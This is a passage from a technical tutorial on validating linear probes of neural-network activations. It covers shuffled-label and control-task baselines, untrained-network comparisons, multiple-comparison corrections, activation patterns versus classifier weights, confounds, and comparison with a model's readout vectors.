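Projecting the activations onto a random vector and showing that the groups overlap is a weak control, because they nearly always will. Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1984 (restated in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, 2008) that if many high-dimensional data vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly orthogonal to one another, most one-dimensional projections of them look close to Gaussian, whatever structure the data have.

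Beating a random vector shows only that the search did some optimising, because a random vector misses real differences between groups as well as imaginary ones. Suppose the means of two groups in 4,096 dimensions lie 8 standard deviations apart, with the same spread in every direction. Along a random vector, the gap between the means is typically 8/√4096, or 0.125 standard deviations, and the best threshold classifies about 52% of inputs correctly. A vector fitted to coin-toss labels classifies 100% of its training inputs correctly if there are few enough of them.

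A fair control has to go through the same optimisation as the direction it is compared with. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked for a direction in language models that tracks the answer to yes/no questions about causes, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer in a described world. They compared it with a random direction and with a "sham" direction, which they found by running the whole procedure again on questions about made-up words. In one test, they removed each direction from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how far the model's predictions still differed between a question and its reversed version. Removing the original direction cut the difference by 96.3%, removing the sham cut it by 31.7%, and removing the random direction left it almost unchanged (+0.7%). With only the random control, a reader would have attributed the whole 96.3% cut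 to the content of the original questions, including the third or so that the sham also produced.

### Held-out inputs

The simplest check is to score the vector on inputs that were not used to find it. How the researcher divides the inputs between finding the vector and testing it matters more than the number of inputs.

Suppose someone writes 20 sentence templates, ten for each group, and fills each with 50 different names to make 1,000 prompts. If the activations depend mostly on the template, they form 20 tight clusters. The search then has to separate only 20 points in effect, and in a layer of 64 units some vector will do that for any assignment of templates to groups. A random split of the prompts puts every template in both the training set and the test set, so the held-out accuracy will also be near 100%. The researcher should do this instead:

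1. List what the inputs share: templates, source documents, speakers, or pairs that differ by one word.
2. Assign each whole template, document or pair to either the training set or the test set.
3. Compute the averages and standard deviations for scaling, and choose the layer, penalty and stopping point, on the training set alone.
4. Score the vector once on the test set, and report how many templates or documents it contains as well as how many inputs.

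Ding and Zhang kept each question and its reversed version on the same side of the train-test split. As a harder test, they fitted the probe only on questions whose evidence agreed with common sense, then applied it unchanged to questions whose evidence contradicted common sense. A probe that read off the commonsense answer would have got nearly all of the second set wrong. Their probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported with an accuracy of at least 0.969 in all eight models.

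A small test set leaves a wide margin of error. A vector with a true error rate of 10% has a 4% chance of classifying all of 30 independent held-out inputs correctly. Splitting the data also won't reveal a confound that is present in all of it. If every prompt in one group is longer than every prompt in the other, a vector that measures length will separate the groups on new templates too.

### The shuffled-label control

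Held-out accuracy needs a yardstick, and 50% is often the wrong one, for instance if the groups are unequal or the researcher picked the best of many runs. The shuffled-label control finds out what the complete procedure scores when the labels carry no information:

1. Run the search on the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the inputs, keeping the group sizes. If whole templates belong to one group, shuffle the labels among templates.
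3. Repeat the entire search from the beginning, including scaling, restarts, choice of layer and stopping rule, and record the score.
4. Do this B times and count the shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as good) / (1 + B).

The extra 1 counts the real labelling. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is equivalent to another random shuffle. Its score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of B + 1 scores, so p is 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that this guarantee holds for any B. A small B only makes the test coarser, because p can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. Ding and Zhang report a bootstrap probability of 0 that their shuffled control matches the real probe,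 a value this formula can't produce.

The score should normally come from held-out inputs. In a layer with 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, training accuracy is 100% for the real labels and for every shuffle, so p is 1 however strong the real difference is. The size of the gap between the groups can still be informative on training data. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) describes a test based on this gap. The test fits a direction, projects the data onto it, computes a two-sample statistic and compares it with the values from repeating these steps with permuted labels. The direction can be the difference of means, a support vector machine's vector or the maximal data piling direction, among others. A principal component is unsuitable because it is computed without the labels, so it is the same after every shuffle.

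The four inputs of the running example allow only six shuffles, so we can list them all. A vector can perfectly separate the groups in four of the six, so p is 4/6. With ten inputs per group and continuously varying noise, a vector can perfectly separate the groups at threshold zero in at most 40 of the 184,756 balanced labellings, so p is below 0.0003.

A plain shuffle can be too easy to beat, because it destroys every connection between the labels and the inputs, including uninteresting ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same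 position. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The real probes beat this stricter control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

A low p-value indicates some connection between the activations and the labels. It does not measure how strong that connection is, and with enough inputs, even 52% accuracy can give a low p-value. It also does not show whether the vector tracks the intended property or something correlated with it.

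### Control tasks

A probe can pass a held-out test without finding anything interesting. For example, the word "the" has the same part of speech nearly every time, so a probe that recognises individual words can tag new sentences using the part of speech it memorised for each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control that measures how well a probe can do by this kind of memorising.

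Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags. Every occurrence of a word received the same tag, whatever its context. Unlike with fully shuffled labels, a probe can predict these labels in new sentences, but only by identifying the word and having memorized its arbitrary tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

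The probes were trained on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, using about 40,000 sentences. MLP here means a small neural network with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP could have reached its score almost entirely by memorising words. Dropout, a common way to limit memorisation, didn't reliably help, but cutting the hidden layer to ten units did. Even the linear probe learned random tags with 71.2% accuracy, so choosing a linear probe doesn't by itself rule out memorisation.

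The control also changed which of ELMo's layers looked better. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes on that layer use word identity to guess the tag. If so, the second layer represents grammar better despite its lower accuracy.

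The same method works for a vector that separates two groups, using any unit that recurs, such as a name, template or position. The researcher gives each one a random label, uses that label every time the unit appears, and runs the search. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this with positions, in addition to its shuffle.

A high score on random labels may reflect the layer as much as the probe, so low selectivity is not clear evidence against a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random word tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. Each random label is a fixed function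 of the word, so a layer that represents words clearly will make the labels easy to predict.

High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe works by memorising words, but the probe may still rely on sentence length, topic or anything else that the random tags don't reproduce. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes further than the control supports when it takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

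### An untrained network as the baseline

The checks so far test whether the activations contain information about the label, but not whether training put it there. To test that, the researcher resets the network's weights to random values, records activations for the same inputs, and repeats the search. Doing this with B different random networks gives a p-value by the formula above, with random networks in place of shuffles.

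*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested linear probes on every layer of the language model BERT, using them to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reset copies of the model. Probes on the copies can still do well because the copies receive the words of the review, and words such as "awful" largely reveal whether it is positive or negative. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than the reset copies.

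The same paper tried a less drastic reset on a small language model, Pythia-160m. It kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised everything after them. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A linear fit explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was statistically very clear, at about 25 standard deviations. But much of the information about location was already in the embeddings. A full reset would have shown that this information came from training, but not which part of the network held it.

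The paper also lists baselines such as resetting a single block, using a partly trained checkpoint, and applying a random rotation to the activations. A random rotation can't test whether a linear separation exists, because applying the same rotation to w and every activation leaves all the projections unchanged. Plain gradient descent from zero on the rotated activations finds the rotated w.

The information a probe finds in an untrained network is real, because it comes from the input. Alain and Bengio's random layers made digits easier to classify, as described earlier, and the three-unit layer shows why this is possible. Suppose its input is the pair (s, n) and each unit is a weighted sum of the two with random weights. Some combination of any two units almost certainly cancels n, so the untrained layer also allows perfect separation. The trained layer can't beat that score, even though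 its output depends on s through h1. If a trained network only matches the untrained baseline, the probe therefore gives no evidence of learning, but the network may still use the label.

Accuracy and selectivity can also lead to different conclusions when a trained network is compared with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on its outputs tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Judged by accuracy alone, the trained layer seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech, but its higher selectivity suggests that its probe relies less on recognising individual words.

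### Trying many layers, positions and seeds

Someone who searches 32 layers and reports the best one has run 32 tests. If the labels are meaningless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81%. Searching over positions and random seeds as well multiplies the number of tests. Held-out accuracy doesn't correct for this search if the researcher uses it to choose the best vector. With 100 held-out inputs in two equal groups, the best of 50 unrelated and useless vectors will score about 61% on average.

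There are three ways to correct for this:

- **Divide the threshold.** For 32 layers, require p < 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This is safe but needs at least 640 shuffles, because the lowest possible p is 1/(B + 1). It is also too strict if neighbouring layers give similar results.
- **Shuffle the whole selection.** For each shuffle, search all layers, positions and seeds with the same shuffled labels and keep only the best score. Compare the real best score with these. This automatically allows for similar layers, and even 20 shuffles can reach p < 0.05.
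- **Choose on separate data.** Pick the layer and seed on one set of inputs and report the score on another.

Ding and Zhang chose the layer using commonsense questions and reported results on the other questions. As a further check, they scored the probe at two layers fixed in advance, and its scores still exceeded 0.919.

Neuroscientists call the mistake of using the same data to select something and then to test it circular analysis, or double dipping. A much-cited 2009 paper by Kriegeskorte and colleagues describes the problem. Suppose a researcher looks through thousands of small brain regions, keeps those whose activity correlates best with a behaviour, and reports their average correlation from the same scans. That average will be too high, because the selection favoured regions where noise happened to raise the correlation. Running an ordinary t-test on the training projections of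 a separating vector is the same mistake. Gradient descent has already adjusted w to separate those projections, so the test can give a tiny p-value even when the labels are random. If the data pile completely, the spread within the groups is zero and the t-statistic is infinite. Dropping "ambiguous" inputs after looking at their projections is also circular, even if everything else uses held-out data.

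The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to another 2009 demonstration, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found small regions that seemed to respond, because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise with a randomly reset BERT and 300 film reviews. It correlates each principal component of each layer with the sentiment of the review, and some correlations reach p < 0.05. The paper deliberately omits the correction, which it says should remove these weak correlations. Correction does not remove the film-review result described above, in which probes did much better than guessing, but did so on random networks too.

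### When the output doesn't follow the label

A label can pass these checks and still have little to do with what the network outputs. Ding and Zhang's probe held up on new questions, beat shuffled labels by 0.30 to 0.36 in accuracy, and did not depend on a lucky choice of layer. It was right at least 96.9% of the time on a set of 80 questions, but the models' own yes/no answers to the same questions were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Moving the activation along the direction by up to two standard deviations changed the models' accuracy by at most 2.5 points, which Ding and Zhang treat as no detectable effect. Removing the direction did affect the models' predictions, as the earlier figure of 96.3% indicates, so the direction probably plays some role in the computation. The checks on the labels could not have predicted either result.

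In the three-unit layer, the unused vector (0, 0, 1) also passes the held-out and shuffled-label checks. If the input encoded s in a way that random layers couldn't extract, the vector would beat the untrained baseline as well.

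## What the vector's coordinates do and do not show

Even when a separating vector has passed these checks, so the groups really do differ along it, the sizes of its weights don't reliably show which units hold the label. In the three-unit layer, the vector (1, −1, 0) separates the groups perfectly and gives h2 as much weight as h1, although h2 contains only noise. The vector (0, 0, 1) separates them equally well and gives h1 no weight, although h1 contains s.

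### Weights that cancel noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* for classifiers trained on brain recordings, where the inputs are measurement channels instead of units. Their first example matches h1 and h2. One channel records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, the other records only the disturbance, and the best classifier subtracts the second from the first. Both weights are nonzero, which shows only that at least one channel contains the signal.

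In their second example, the group averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second channel has the same average in both groups. Within each group, the channels have variances 1.02 and 0.15 and covariance −0.30. Fisher's vector S⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, 2), so it still gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, adding twice the second channel to the first reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

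*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) describes the same effect geometrically. A weight vector must be perpendicular to the direction in which a disturbance enters to remove it completely. In the three-unit layer, the noise enters along (1, 1, 0), so every perfect separator has the form (a, −a, b). The direction of w therefore depends heavily on the noise.

A unit with a small weight may still carry information about the label. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that an informative part of a brain scan may get zero weight when other parts are enough to decode the label, especially under a penalty that favours sparse weights. Such a penalty selects a few units that are enough for prediction, but they may not be all the units that carry the label.

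Haufe and colleagues measured how much a classifier's weights can differ from the layout of the signal. They simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements on an 8 × 8 grid of channels, with a signal and a stronger disturbance that overlapped in one corner. The weights of a logistic regression had a correlation with the signal's true layout of only 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a sparse penalty and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. All three versions had large weights in a corner that contained the disturbance but no signal. These weights were so consistent across the datasets that they would have differed significantly from zero in a statistical test.

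### From weights to an activation pattern

To find out which units vary with the projection, one can reverse the question and predict each unit from p = w·h. After centring the activations, write

h = a p + e,

where a is a list of d numbers and the remainder e is uncorrelated with p. Multiplying both sides by p and averaging over inputs removes e and leaves Cov(h, p) = a Var(p). The left side equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over both groups together, so

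a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

The activation pattern of a vector w is a = Σw / (wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations x. The denominator is the variance of the projection p = wᵀx and only rescales the pattern, so Σw gives its direction. Each entry of a is the slope from regressing one unit's activation on p. Haufe and colleagues prove that a is the only vector for which the remainder x − ap is uncorrelated with p. For several vectors, stored as the columns of W, the patterns are the columns of ΣWΣₚ⁻¹, where Σₚ is the covariance matrix of the projections. If the projections are correlated, the factor Σₚ⁻¹ can change the patterns' directions as well as their lengths.

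In the three-unit layer, every vector (a, −a, b) has the projection (a + b)s. With groups of equal size, the covariances of h1, h2 and h3 with this projection are a + b, 0 and a + b. The pattern of every perfect separator is therefore proportional to (1, 0, 1), the direction of the difference of means. The table adds three vectors whose projections contain some noise. The noise is ±1, and each pattern is rescaled so that its first entry is 1.

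| Vector w | Projection | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | s | (1, 0, 1) |
| (1, −1, 0) | s | (1, 0, 1) |
| (3, −3, −2) | s | (1, 0, 1) |
| (1, −1, 2), limit of gradient descent | 3s | (1, 0, 1) |
| (1, −0.48, 1.48), after 100 steps | 2.48s + 0.52n | (1, 0.17, 0.83) |
| (1, 0, 1), after one step | 2s + n | (1, 0.33, 0.67) |
| (1, 0, 0), the readout vector | s + n | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |

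The first three vectors have identical projections, so they must have identical patterns. Any component that a random start or Adam left along (1, −1, −1) is absent from the pattern, because the activations don't vary in that direction and Σ maps it to zero.

The last three rows show the method's main weakness. If noise remains in the projection, units that carry only noise appear in the pattern. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial that recommends the transformation, therefore advises caution with patterns from classifiers that perform poorly.

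Computing the pattern takes only the covariance of each unit with the projection, not a full d × d matrix. Σ has to be computed over both groups together, because the within-group covariance S from Fisher's ratio gives Sw = 0 for every perfect separator in the three-unit layer. A researcher who trained the probe on standardised activations should convert the weights back to the original scale before computing the pattern.

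### What the pattern adds to the difference of means

For some probes, the pattern Σw adds nothing to the difference of means δ, which anyone can compute without training a classifier. A least-squares fit to labels of ±1 gives w = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y), so Σw = Cov(h, y), which is exactly δ/2 when the groups are equal in size. The same holds, up to scale, for linear discriminant analysis without a penalty. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that in this case the pattern completely removes the influence of "suppressor variables", which help a classifier only by cancelling noise.

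Agreement between the pattern and the difference of means is therefore weak evidence that a direction is real. Training projections can pile up completely even with coin-toss labels, and when they do, p equals the label on every training input and Σw is again δ/2. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that the projection varies with something besides the label. The readout vector's pattern, (2, 1, 1), is 30° from the difference of means because the vector's projection contains n.

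*Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) objects that multiplying by the covariance can blur where the best distinction lies. The objection is fair if we want to know how the probe works. A probe with weights (1, −1, 0) needs h2, since replacing h2 with zero would reduce its accuracy from 100% to 75%, counting ties as half right. The pattern instead shows which units vary with the projection, so it gives h2 a zero.

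Neither list shows which units the network uses. Haufe and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a surgeon who has to decide where to cut without damaging a function. A surgeon who relied on the pattern (1, 0, 1) in the three-unit layer would treat h1 and h3 alike, although the output does not depend on h3.

The pattern also depends on the scale of the units, so a unit with large values can have a large entry even if it is only weakly correlated with the label. Dividing each covariance by the unit's standard deviation gives correlations instead, but these fall wherever noise is strong. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, correlations between single channels and the label recovered the signal's layout less well than covariances did (0.87, against 0.96 or more), because the disturbance hid part of the signal. Both the covariances and the correlations are worth looking at.

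*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the size of each entry and ignores its sign, because class labels, regularisation and correlated sources can influence the sign. But with two groups and a fixed choice of which one is +1, the sign is worth keeping because it shows which group has the higher activation.

### How stable the weights are

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the three kinds of vector for its 150 probes, which predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. The probes cover 25 tasks, three layers and two models (LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B).

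| Median cosine | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Least similar pair across folds: weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar pair across folds: pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Least similar pair across folds: difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper attributes the difference between weights and patterns to noise cancellation, but scale could explain part of it, because the paper computed these cosines on unstandardised activations. For example, if two units have independent noise with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and their group gaps are also 1 and 10, Fisher's weights are (1, 0.1) and the pattern is (1, 10). Their cosine is only 0.20, although no noise cancels. After standardising the activations, both vectors are (1, 1) and their cosine is 1. Reporting the cosine for both raw and standardised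 activations would show how much of the difference comes from scale.

The stability figures come from training each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. Any two versions therefore share three quarters of their training questions, which makes them look more alike than independent probes would. For a rough correction, treat each vector as a stable part of length one plus a sampling error of squared length r that behaves like the error of an average. The expected cosine is then

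(1 + 0.75r)/(1 + r) for versions that share three quarters of their data, and 1/(1 + r) for versions that share none.

Even with no stable part, the overlap alone would produce a cosine of about 0.75. Without the overlap, cosines of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.99 would fall to about 0.28, 0.36 and 0.96. This correction ignores that the paper reports the least similar of ten pairs and that the penalty was chosen separately for each fold. But it suggests that on fresh questions the weights would change far more than 0.82 implies, while the difference of means would hardly change.

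The probes' weight vectors differed noticeably but performed almost equally well. The median standard deviation of AUROC across folds was only 0.011, so the scores gave little indication of these differences.

To measure stability, a researcher can repeat the search in several ways:

- **New seeds on the same data.** Differences come from the optimiser, for example from a random start.
- **Two halves with no shared questions or templates.** Differences include sampling error, and the cosine is free of the overlap problem.
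- **Resamples of whole questions or templates.** These show which individual entries keep their sign and rough size.

Each comparison should cover the weights, the patterns and the projections of the same held-out inputs. It also needs a shuffled-label baseline, because patterns can line up even when the labels are random. If one direction accounts for 90% of the variance of the activations, the differences of means from two random splits will both lie mostly along it, and their cosine will typically be near +0.9 or −0.9.

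### Labels that name the wrong thing

A researcher usually names a vector after the label used to find it. The name can be wrong even if the vector is stable and the separation holds on new data.

A vector that separates two groups may be a sum of directions for simpler properties. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A probe along the sum of the two would seem to detect a "red triangle" feature. If each property adds 1 to the projection when it is present, red triangles project to 2, shapes with only one of the properties to 1, and everything else to 0. A threshold of 1.5 then picks out red triangles perfectly, although nothing in the layer represents the combination.

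The average projections of four groups can distinguish a vector that is the sum of a "red" direction and a "triangle" direction from a single feature that responds only to red triangles. The calculation starts with the average for red triangles, subtracts the averages for other red shapes and for other triangles, and adds the average for the remaining shapes. The sum of two directions gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while the single feature gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The calculation needs all four groups, so it can't be done with a dataset of only red triangles and blue circles.

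The choice of negative examples causes a related problem. To find a "politician" feature, a researcher might compare the names of politicians with other people's names. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the probe could then find a feature for anything political, including the names of parties. If the negative examples were random words instead, the probe could find a feature for people in general, because few random words refer to people.

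A vector can score very well on a test set and still have the wrong name if the negatives that would reveal the mistake are rare. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the full text, and the rest came from section titles. Suppose a million words of text include 5,000 words from paper titles and 10,000 from section titles, and a neuron responds to all of them. A test set with 1,000 words from paper titles and 1,000 random other words will contain only about ten from section titles, so 99% of the neuron's detections will look correct. In the full text, two thirds of its detections are words from section titles. Checking which words in ordinary, unlabelled text have the highest projections can reveal this mistake.

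False positives and false negatives can suggest a better name for a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects passive verbs and found one that responded to all of them, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some participles, so "passive verb" was too narrow. When they looked for a verb neuron, they found one that missed passive verbs and several other kinds, so "verb" was too broad.

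A probe can also detect a different property that correlates with the label. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true from false completions of factual sentences. Probes restricted to a few neurons did poorly, but a probe with about 1,024 neurons reached 90% accuracy on the best layer. They suspect that this probe detected a reaction to unexpected completions rather than falsehood. Testing the probe on common false completions, such as popular misconceptions, would help distinguish the two explanations.

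### Breaking the confound

We can illustrate a confound by changing what h3 represents in the three-unit layer. Suppose one group of prompts is about sport (s = +1) and the other about cooking (s = −1), and every sport prompt is long and every cooking prompt is short. Let h3 be the length ℓ, which is +1 for long prompts and −1 for short ones, while h1 and h2 remain s + n and n. On the training prompts ℓ = s, so every calculation so far still holds. The table shows what happens on new prompts where the sport prompts are short and the cooking prompts are long.

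| Vector | Projection | Accuracy for topic, ℓ = s | Accuracy for topic, ℓ = −s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | s | 100% | 100% |
| (3, −3, −2) | 3s − 2ℓ | 100% | 100% |
| (0, 0, 1) | ℓ | 100% | 0% |
| (1, −1, 2) | s + 2ℓ | 100% | 0% |

All four vectors have the same pattern on the training prompts, and this pattern equals the direction of the difference of means, so neither the pattern nor the difference of means can reveal the confound. Gradient descent from zero approaches the last vector when the noise is ±1. Although "sport" is the wrong name for this vector, new seeds, folds and resamples will keep producing nearly the same one, because every subset of the training prompts contains the same confound.

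Scoring a vector on prompts where the label and its rival disagree is the most direct test. Ding and Zhang's test on questions whose evidence contradicted common sense, described earlier, has this form. More generally, a researcher can do the following:

1. Label every input with rival properties, such as length, topic, template and position in the text.
2. Within each group, check whether the projection varies with a rival property. The group label is constant there, so it can't explain the variation.
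3. Find a separating vector for each rival label, and compare its pattern and difference of means with the original ones.
4. Collect or write inputs on which the label and the rival disagree, and score the original vector against both.

If the label and the rival agree on every input, as in the first set of prompts, the second and third steps can't separate them, and only new inputs will help. Even a successful test rules out only the rivals it covers. Gurnee and colleagues trained language probes on parliamentary proceedings, and warn that such probes might detect a style or topic instead. If a vector found this way represents French, it should also work on French recipes and text messages.

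A vector can fail on new data because the noise has changed, even if it was named correctly. For example, if h2 = −n in a new dataset from the original layer, where h3 = s, the projection onto (1, −1, 0) becomes s + 2n. With noise of ±1, its accuracy falls to 50%, while (0, 0, 1) still works perfectly. The difference of means has not changed. Haufe and colleagues point out that one can combine an old pattern a with the covariance of new data by solving Σ_new w = a for w. Here the shortest solution is proportional to (1, 1, 2), which separates the groups perfectly again, and finding it requires no new labels. If the old weights fail but this vector works, the noise caused the failure. Transfer is also best measured with AUROC, because a shift in the average activation can make the old threshold wrong without changing the order of the projections.

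*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports a transfer test in which the probe for each of 25 tasks was applied to the other 24. In both models, 587 of the 600 combinations scored above chance. With transfer, the average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.66 for LLaMA and from 0.80 to 0.63 for Qwen, so more than half of the advantage over chance disappeared. Control probes that could use only a state's position in the text transferred at 0.52 and 0.51, so position is unlikely to explain the remaining advantage.

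Probes transferred better between tasks of the same reasoning type, such as two logical tasks, than between types (0.71 against 0.65 for LLaMA, 0.67 against 0.62 for Qwen). In LLaMA, they transferred better among the three arithmetic tasks than between those tasks and any other type. The paper suggests that the arithmetic tasks share a way of encoding which states will succeed. But these are also the only tasks with numeric answers, so the probes may have learned the answer format rather than the arithmetic. Arithmetic questions with multiple-choice answers would test this.

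## Comparing the vector with what later layers read

A vector can pass every check so far and still have no effect on the output, because those checks use only activations and labels. The later layers' weights determine how the output responds to a small change in the activation, so comparing them with w can help show whether w affects the output. This comparison requires no new labels and no edits to the activations.

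### The readout vector of a final linear layer

Suppose the layer feeds directly into a final linear layer. For each possible answer k, the final layer computes an output z_k = v_k·h + c_k, where v_k is a list of d weights and c_k is a constant. For two answers A and B,

z_A − z_B = (v_A − v_B)·h + (c_A − c_B).

The readout vector is u = v_A − v_B. If w has length one and the activation moves from h to h + tw, the output difference changes by

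u·(h + tw) − u·h = t(w·u) = t‖u‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and u. If the network converts its outputs into probabilities with the usual softmax function, z_A − z_B is the logarithm of the odds of A against B. A change of 1 then multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

The relevant comparison is between w and the difference v_A − v_B, rather than v_A alone. Adding the same vector to every v_k shifts all the outputs equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can turn v_A towards or away from w. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language model's probabilities depend only on the part of the activation that lies in the span of such differences. Two models can therefore make identical predictions while the rest of their activations differ.

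The size of the unread part depends on the number of possible answers. With ten classes, the differences span at most nine dimensions, so a final hidden layer of 512 units has at least 503 unread dimensions. In a language model with 4,096 units and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the differences will usually span the whole space. Every direction then affects some output, so a direction can be unread only for a particular pair of answers.

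*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a concept such as grammatical gender a single output-side vector, even though many pairs of words differ in that concept. According to the restatement in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the difference between the output vectors of two words that differ only in the concept must always be a positive multiple of that vector. A researcher can check how closely this holds by comparing the differences across pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress".

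### Cosine against correlation

In the three-unit layer, the output is h1, and u = (1, 0, 0). The table compares five vectors that separate the groups perfectly, again with noise of ±1.

| Vector w | Projection | Correlation with the output | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | s | 0.71 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 2) | s | 0.71 | −0.41 |
| (1, −1, 2) | 3s | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| (2, −2, 1) | 3s | 0.71 | 0.67 |
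| (1, −1, 0) | s | 0.71 | 0.71 |

All five projections are positive multiples of s, so they correlate equally with the output. But moving one unit along (1, −1, 0) raises the output by 0.71, moving one unit along (0, 0, 1) does not change it, and moving one unit along (−1, 1, 2) lowers it by 0.41. So correlation with the output is no evidence that the network uses a direction. The projection onto (0, 0, 1) correlates with the output only because h3 and h1 both contain s.

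The two measures have the same form. The correlation between the projection w·h and the output u·h is

wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw × uᵀΣu),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix gives the cosine. The correlation therefore includes every tendency of the units to vary together in the data, whether or not the later layers read those units.

The same ambiguity arises in trained models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compares two kinds of vector for classifying the failures of a medical language model. Probe weights reached 51.2% accuracy and contrastive vectors 51.5%, although their geometry was quite different. Comparing each kind with u could easily lead to different conclusions about what the model reads.

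### The cosine depends on the units' scale

The cosine has a weakness too, because it changes under the rescaling described earlier, which doubles a unit's values and halves the weight that later layers apply to it. Rescaling h1 this way turns u into (0.5, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 2) into (0.5, −1, 2), and their cosine falls from 0.41 to 0.22.

The reason, according to Yao and colleagues, is that comparing two such vectors by angle requires assuming an inner product, while applying a readout to a change in the activation does not. In the example, the difference of means changes from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 0, 2), but its product with u remains 2.

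This product, u·δ, does not depend on the scale, but it adds little because, for a linear final layer, it is exactly the gap between the two groups' average outputs, which the researcher could measure without looking inside the network. Replacing the difference of means δ with the activation pattern a doesn't help either, because u·a is the slope from regressing the output on the projection, which is the correlation again in different units. In the three-unit layer, u·a is positive even for (0, 0, 1), whose only nonzero entry is for a unit that does not affect the output.

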